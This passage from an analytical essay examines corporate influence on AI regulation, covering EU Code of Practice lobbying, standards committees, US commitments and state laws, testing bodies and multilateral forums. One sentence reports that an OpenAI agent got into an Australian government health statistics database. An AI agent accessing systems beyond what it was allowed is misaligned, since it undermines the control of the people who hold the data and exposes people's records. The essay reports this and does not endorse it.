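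As for the cause, the sequence is suggestive. Two companies asked for a specific change in the same words, and the next draft contained it. Most allegations of capture have much weaker evidence behind them. But other pressures pushed in the same direction:

- **The US government:** Vice President JD Vance attacked EU regulation at the Paris summit in February 2025, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs over European digital rules. The US Mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. News of the letter came in late April, after the third draft, so it is more likely to have affected the final text.
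- **The Commission's simplification drive:** by April 2025 the Commission had a plan to cut red tape and make Europe a leader in AI. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, warned that this put the Code in a difficult political position.

These pressures were linked to the companies. A week after Meta and Google criticised the Code, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, promised that it would not create "any extra burden". The companies could also threaten not to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that some officials treated the big firms' signatures as the measure of success, which gave those firms power over the text. They report that a few US companies had exclusive access to a late version of the Code. They think the Commission underrated its own position, because it could have given the Code official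 status without any signatures, and companies that refused to sign would still have to obey the Act.

There is strong evidence that industry influenced the Code, and capture is a plausible explanation of the discrimination clause. But nobody has shown that the chairs would have kept the stricter version without the lobbying. There is little support here for LeCun's accusation, since the companies that could most easily afford to comply with strict rules were asking for weaker ones.

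Earlier lobbying on the Act itself followed much the same pattern. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed EU officials to soften the bill while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. That autumn France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation for general-purpose models, which suited the French developer Mistral. Lawmakers kept binding duties but exempted many open-source models from some of them, which helps open-source rivals rather than shutting them out.

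The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Industry had lobbied for more time, but the Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards were not ready.

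### Who writes the standards?

The Commission can ask standards organisations to work out the technical details of an EU law. If it approves the resulting standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow the standard get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities treat them as complying with the law. Companies may comply in other ways, but following the standard is usually easiest. The people who write the standard therefore decide much of what the law requires in practice, such as how much testing for bias is enough.

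For the AI Act this work falls to JTC 21, a joint committee of two private European organisations, CEN and CENELEC. They do not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) used LinkedIn and other public pages to identify 143 people who appeared to take part. Of these, 54 worked for companies, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities or think tanks and 13 for civil society. Companies and consultancies together made up 55%.

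The method misses people who do not advertise their membership, and the European Commission puts the total membership at more than 200. In its reply to a complaint about the committee, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may be consistent. If consultants describe themselves as independent, 89 of the 143 people on the campaigners' list, or 62%, also fall outside companies. It then matters whom the consultants work for, which they do not have to disclose publicly.

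National delegations vote in JTC 21, but the groups the EU funds to represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment do not. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. In the French committee on AI, more than half the members came from industry and 4% from civil society. In the British one, civil society had two of 89 members. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the position agreed at home. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager.

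Companies do not hold all the important posts. A body representing small businesses chairs the working group on risk and quality management, and the European trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU gives that confederation about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, which would pay for only a few specialists.

JTC 21 also borrows from ISO/IEC SC 42, the international committee on AI standards. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to international ones. There is no recent headcount for SC 42, but Corporate Europe Observatory found that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired it and that staff of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. Company representatives edited six of seven international standards with a named editor.

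The companies lost at least one important fight. Participants said big US technology firms pushed hard to use an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to meet the Act's requirement for quality management. The standard, which a Microsoft employee had edited, treats risk as a risk to the organisation, so a firm could have balanced people's rights against its own profits. JTC 21 decided to go through it line by line instead of adopting it whole, and the Commission ruled it unsuitable. The argument took up more than a year, and some participants suspected the companies of stalling. There is no proof that they did, but they stood to gain from delay, since late standards became a reason to postpone the law.

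In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, ruled on Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint. She found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also suggested ways for the Commission to push the standards bodies towards more openness. Her finding on the review answers the charge that nobody checks the committee's work, but outsiders still cannot see who asked for what.

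### From promises to laws

The United States had few federal rules on AI for companies to weaken. In July 2023, seven developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including security testing before release, protection of model weights and ways to identify AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later.

That September the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held the first of nine closed-door AI Insight Forums. The guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, objected that the country's biggest monopolists were advising Congress in private. The roadmap that followed in May 2024 called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation but proposed few firm rules. Civil society groups responded with a "shadow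 report". The guest list was broader than critics sometimes imply, but the critics' influence is harder to find in the roadmap.

The same month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Critics of self-regulation mainly object that the company chooses the limit, decides whether it has crossed it, and faces no legal penalty if it breaks its promise. Supporters reply that companies can make promises faster than governments can pass laws, and that this lets everyone find out which practices work.

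*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure only visible compliance, and a company may do more than it discloses, especially on security. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A low score shows that a framework is weak but not that the company broke its promise, because the criteria go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul.

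Some states have since turned these promises into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, making it the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

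Companies got part of what they wanted from these laws. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The state's later law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, mostly requires the leading laboratories to do what they had already promised. The companies therefore influenced the law's content, even if their lobbyists drafted none of it. But they now face penalties, and Illinois also requires outside audits. The laws don't seem to be much of a barrier to newcomers either, since New York's applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts nearly every start-up.

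### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) is the broadest recent attempt to map corporate influence. It lists 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings, ignoring existing laws, exaggerating what AI can do and "playing victim". Two team members read each of 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common groups were attempts to shape public debate and ways of evading the law, and the most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation.

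The results depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. They took 25 from a collection they had built while discussing regulatory capture and 75 from Reuters coverage around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second. The articles were also hard to classify. Before discussing their answers, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35. They then settled their differences and dropped cases where they could not agree.

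Many of the 27 mechanisms would not meet the two-part test of capture, because a company can lobby or exaggerate without changing any rule. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether the mechanisms affected regulation, and write that the study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs". The 249 instances are reported tactics, and it is unknown how many of them led to captured rules.

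## Would another arrangement work better?

One remedy for too much company influence is to take away the companies' seats. The main objection is that the remaining participants would know too little. *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that companies developed nearly 90% of the world's most notable AI models in 2024. It argues that outcomes depend on capability, even though those with authority set the rules.

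### The companies' case for a seat

Developers know what their unreleased models can do and which safeguards users have learned to get around. They must also carry out whatever governments agree, and a rule won't protect anyone if it requires a test that nobody knows how to run. Business groups made a version of this argument to the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. Their *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which the African technology trade alliance AfICTA put online, offered governments expertise, infrastructure and "implementation experience", and asked for "market-driven standards" in return.

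Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely writing a working line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Officials who rely on published research may therefore end up regulating outdated models.

Supporters can also point to results. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the first summits with strengthening companies' safety teams and producing commitments that the EU's Code of Practice could build on. Two of the memo's 30 authors worked at Google DeepMind, but the claim about commitments is plausible, since California later wrote similar promises into law.

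Many governments accept this reasoning. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral to the G7 summit in June 2026, where they discussed regulation with national leaders at a working lunch (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The EU told the Global Dialogue that the "active involvement of all relevant stakeholders" was as important as the presence of every UN member (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

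The leading laboratories want governments to help govern AI. On 23 September 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that countries had to set safeguards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Amodei wanted an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common testing standards. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the companies that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them".

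All this makes a strong case for hearing companies, but a weaker one for letting them set the agenda or decide. Drug companies also know more about their products than regulators do and have to carry out the rules. Governments deal with this by making them hand over trial data, without giving them a vote on which drugs to approve.

### Testing by public bodies

Critics argue that relying on companies for information gives those companies a way to capture regulators, a worry that also came up in Wei and colleagues' interviews. A company can choose which risks to measure, which results to release and when. Officials who depend on those results may regulate only what the company measured, even if nobody lies to them.

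On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The breach happened in June, but the government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

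The usual proposal is a public body that can test models with its own technical staff. Britain set one up at the time of the Bletchley summit, where companies promised access to their next models. By January 2025 nine countries and the EU's AI Office had formed a network of such bodies, with Kenya as the only African member. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

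These bodies reduce but do not end the government's dependence on companies. Access is still mostly voluntary, so a company that dislikes a tester's questions can refuse the next request. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing and does not directly mention testing. Tanner and colleagues note that it gives the lead to the Treasury and the security agencies, and that it is unclear how the order connects with the center's work.

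Staffing is also a problem, because the people best able to test frontier models often come from the companies that build them. Britain's institute hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. That is a sensible way to get expertise quickly, but having its own staff does not guarantee that an institute's outlook will differ from the companies'.

Governments can also misuse their power over access. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and held up the release of its Mythos model. Whether or not those decisions were justified, a company in dispute with a government has some reason to want a tester that the government does not control.

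Independent evaluators could fill that role. In September 2026, Amodei called for them to have complete access to frontier laboratories. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's proposed framework for US regulation would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would prevent companies from seeking out a lenient one. The assignment system is the more valuable part, because an evaluator who needs the client's next contract has a reason to be lenient even without other ties.

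Participants in a July 2026 discussion summarised by the Brookings Institution also wanted more independent evaluation than public institutes can provide. Brookings, a US think tank, discloses donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The proposal would take some control away from those companies, so their donations are little reason to doubt it.

Testing works best for questions about what a model can do. It does little to address objections to a data centre's water use, or concerns that a few firms own too much of the industry.

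### Leaving it to states

China is the most powerful supporter of the multilateral alternative. It is not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In July 2025 it also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese state media presented as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide (CGTN, 2026). A year later 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

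Only governments can join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its main tasks are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software (RCC, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). Harmonising standards could matter a good deal, but standards are also where company engineers tend to have the most influence, and an intergovernmental organisation will still need somebody to write them.

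Participants in the Brookings discussion called the new World AI Cooperation Organization an exercise in optics, with no Western members and few African ones. The claim about African members looks wrong. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists ten African countries among the founders, about a third of the total, while the OECD's partnership on AI has one African member. The criticism that the organisation has made no clear commitments is harder to answer, though it was only a week old at the time.

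China's support for international rules has limits. Before the UN General Assembly in September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, but China and the United States abstained.

"We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Delhi summit in February 2026. He argued that governance must be local because people's needs differ, and that a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and shuts developing countries out (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

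Kratsios's point about incumbents is the old theory that established firms like strict rules. But in the same speech he promoted a programme to export American AI, most of which comes from incumbents, and announced an "industry-led" effort to write standards for AI agents. Local governance also has a gap, because a regulator in Nairobi can restrict how Kenyan hospitals use a model but has no power to inspect the Californian company that trained it.

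In practice the United States cooperates more than the speeches suggest. It signed the Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the one in Paris, as Brookings points out. In June a senior State Department official said the country was still talking with allies about how to respond to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). In September the United States reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. It seems to prefer small agreements that it can shape, and to object mainly to institutions that could tell it what to do.

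Most governments in the Global South want a forum where they have an equal voice. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries at the UN, called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" and asked for states to remain at the centre (G77, *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2026). It described AI as "first and foremost" a development issue and asked for finance, computing capacity, skills and technology transfer. The South Centre, an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, said in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that "a handful of large economies" could not decide alone.

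### Equal states, unequal citizens

The General Assembly has the advantage of formal equality, since a country without a single AI company has the same vote as the United States. But the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the breadth that makes the UN legitimate also pulls its agreements towards the lowest common denominator. The Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. The Security Council can bind states, but five countries, including the two that abstained in September, hold vetoes.

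Equality between states also does nothing for people whose own governments ignore them. Three legal scholars found in *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Group of 77's statement did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. This may be partly because the bloc has more than 130 member countries, including some very repressive ones, and can publish only what all of them will accept. Uruguay, which read out the group's statement, did refer to human rights law in its own statement.

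Japan's statement also left out human rights, so the omission is not limited to the Global South. The Group of 77 did call for respect for international law and for safeguards against bias and discrimination, so it would be unfair to conclude that its members oppose rights.

Still, campaigners from the same countries asked for very different things. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that two networks of civil society groups in the Global South demanded a moratorium on selling and using systems such as remote biometric recognition and spyware, and a binding treaty on human rights abuses by companies. They also wanted a public computing facility for researchers in developing countries. Their governments would probably welcome the facility, but some of them buy spyware and may oppose the moratorium.

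The consultations before the Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, give a rough measure of how much the choice of participants affects the agenda. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first. A meeting of states alone would therefore have started from different priorities. The governments' priorities might be better for a country with unreliable electricity, and the people who send submissions are not a representative sample. But the difference shows that outsiders can raise issues that governments would leave out.

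Companies also have access to multilateral forums. The briefers on the Security Council's schedule were Amodei, Altman, Clément Delangue of the open-source platform Hugging Face, and the scientist Yoshua Bengio. Roytburg adds that the Council had also invited the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, but mentions no union or rights group. Hallas (2026) reports in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the call by some 20 countries for such a body echoed an earlier proposal by Anthropic. The countries may have reached the idea independently, and it may be a good one, but a company can help set the agenda of an intergovernmental process without formally taking part.

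### Safeguards inside the forums

If neither kind of forum removes company influence, it makes sense to look for rules that limit it while keeping companies' expertise. The main proposals address different failures, and few have been fully tried in AI.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bar experts with large commercial interests | Companies shape the evidence that governments use | Britain asked for this in the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley |
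| Publish meetings and changes to drafts | Outsiders cannot trace who changed a rule | Partly: the EU published drafts of its Code, but not who obtained each change |
| Pay for civil society to take part | Only companies can afford steady attendance | Partly: the EU funds some groups in standards work |
| Give the summits a permanent secretariat | Each host starts again, and nobody tracks promises | Not at the AI summits, though the OECD has one |
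| Follow the São Paulo guidelines | Organisers treat unequal participants as if they were equal | Voluntary, and summit hosts still set their own procedures |
| Certify countries' AI oversight | Companies can move to countries with weak rules | Not for AI, though aviation has a similar system |

Barring experts with conflicts of interest works best for scientific assessments, where governments need facts more than they need the companies' agreement. But it can exclude people with recent experience of frontier models, who often own shares in the companies. A ban on large commercial interests may also miss academics who depend on company funding, unless the organisers publish that funding too. The UN's scientific panel on AI has added a different protection. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

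Publishing records of meetings and draft changes requires few resources and would do the most to settle arguments about corporate capture. Corporate Europe Observatory relied partly on confidential lobbying papers to investigate the EU's Code, and a public record of who asked for each change would have made its work much easier. Some lobbying would move to private calls, but officials who have to explain each change in writing would find it harder to give in to lobbyists without a reason.

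Money for civil society has to come from somewhere other than the companies, for the reason Nanjira Sambuli gave about paid travel. The G77 has asked the UN for travel support too, because officials from poor countries face some of the same costs. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests cheaper additions, including regional consultations, hybrid meetings and explicit targets for balance. Targets would at least give critics something to measure. None of these measures gives anyone more influence over a text that governments negotiate elsewhere.

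The most detailed plan for a secretariat comes from Velasco and colleagues, who include staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that works largely on risks from advanced AI. They propose a small permanent team, hosts chosen two years ahead, and cooperation between past, current and future hosts. This would help outsiders plan and would finally let someone check whether companies had kept their promises from the last summit.

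The same plan would split the summits in two. A core group of leading AI countries would deal with advanced AI, choose the hosts and set its own agenda, while a wider group discussed AI in the public interest. The memo suggests 16 possible core members, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates but no country in Africa or Latin America. It proposes adding the leading laboratories to the core group, perhaps as observers, but its summary doesn't mention a similar role for unions or rights groups. Velasco and colleagues argue that a small group can agree on more and that poorer countries already have a voice in global institutions. They may be right about efficiency, but the plan would make permanent the arrangement that critics disliked at Bletchley, a small meeting that includes companies but excludes most other people.

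Participants in NETmundial+10, a conference on internet governance, adopted the São Paulo guidelines in April 2024. Under these guidelines, organisers should identify differences in power between participants and compensate for them, and show how they reached a decision. This would have helped at the EU's workshops, where model providers met the chairs separately. But an organiser who prefers the companies' advice can ignore the guidelines without penalty.

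Some safety researchers have proposed stronger institutions, including an international body that would certify countries rather than companies (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023). Each country would regulate its own developers to an agreed standard, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. This trade penalty would give states a reason to comply that summit declarations don't. But industry could still weaken the standard while states negotiate it, and the plan is unlikely to be adopted while the country with most of the leading companies refuses any global body.

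### What the public thinks

Polls in the United States show little trust in companies to police themselves. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of about 1,000 American voters, 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The poll was commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,400 American adults, and about six in ten had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

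Pew also asked how much confidence people had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten again had little or none. This weakens any argument from such polls for leaving the matter to states. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and neither included a question about whether companies should help write the rules. Someone can distrust executives to regulate themselves and still want their engineers to answer questions at a hearing.

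A more useful poll would ask separately whether companies should give evidence, choose the topics or have a vote. It would still measure whose authority people accept, which can differ from whose authority deserves acceptance. Few people know how a standards committee works, so the public could support a captured committee or distrust a fair one. Participants in the Brookings discussion noticed a widespread feeling in Western countries that AI is inevitable, and people who feel that way may put up with an arrangement they would not have chosen. Americans who answer a poll also cannot consent on behalf of Kenyans.
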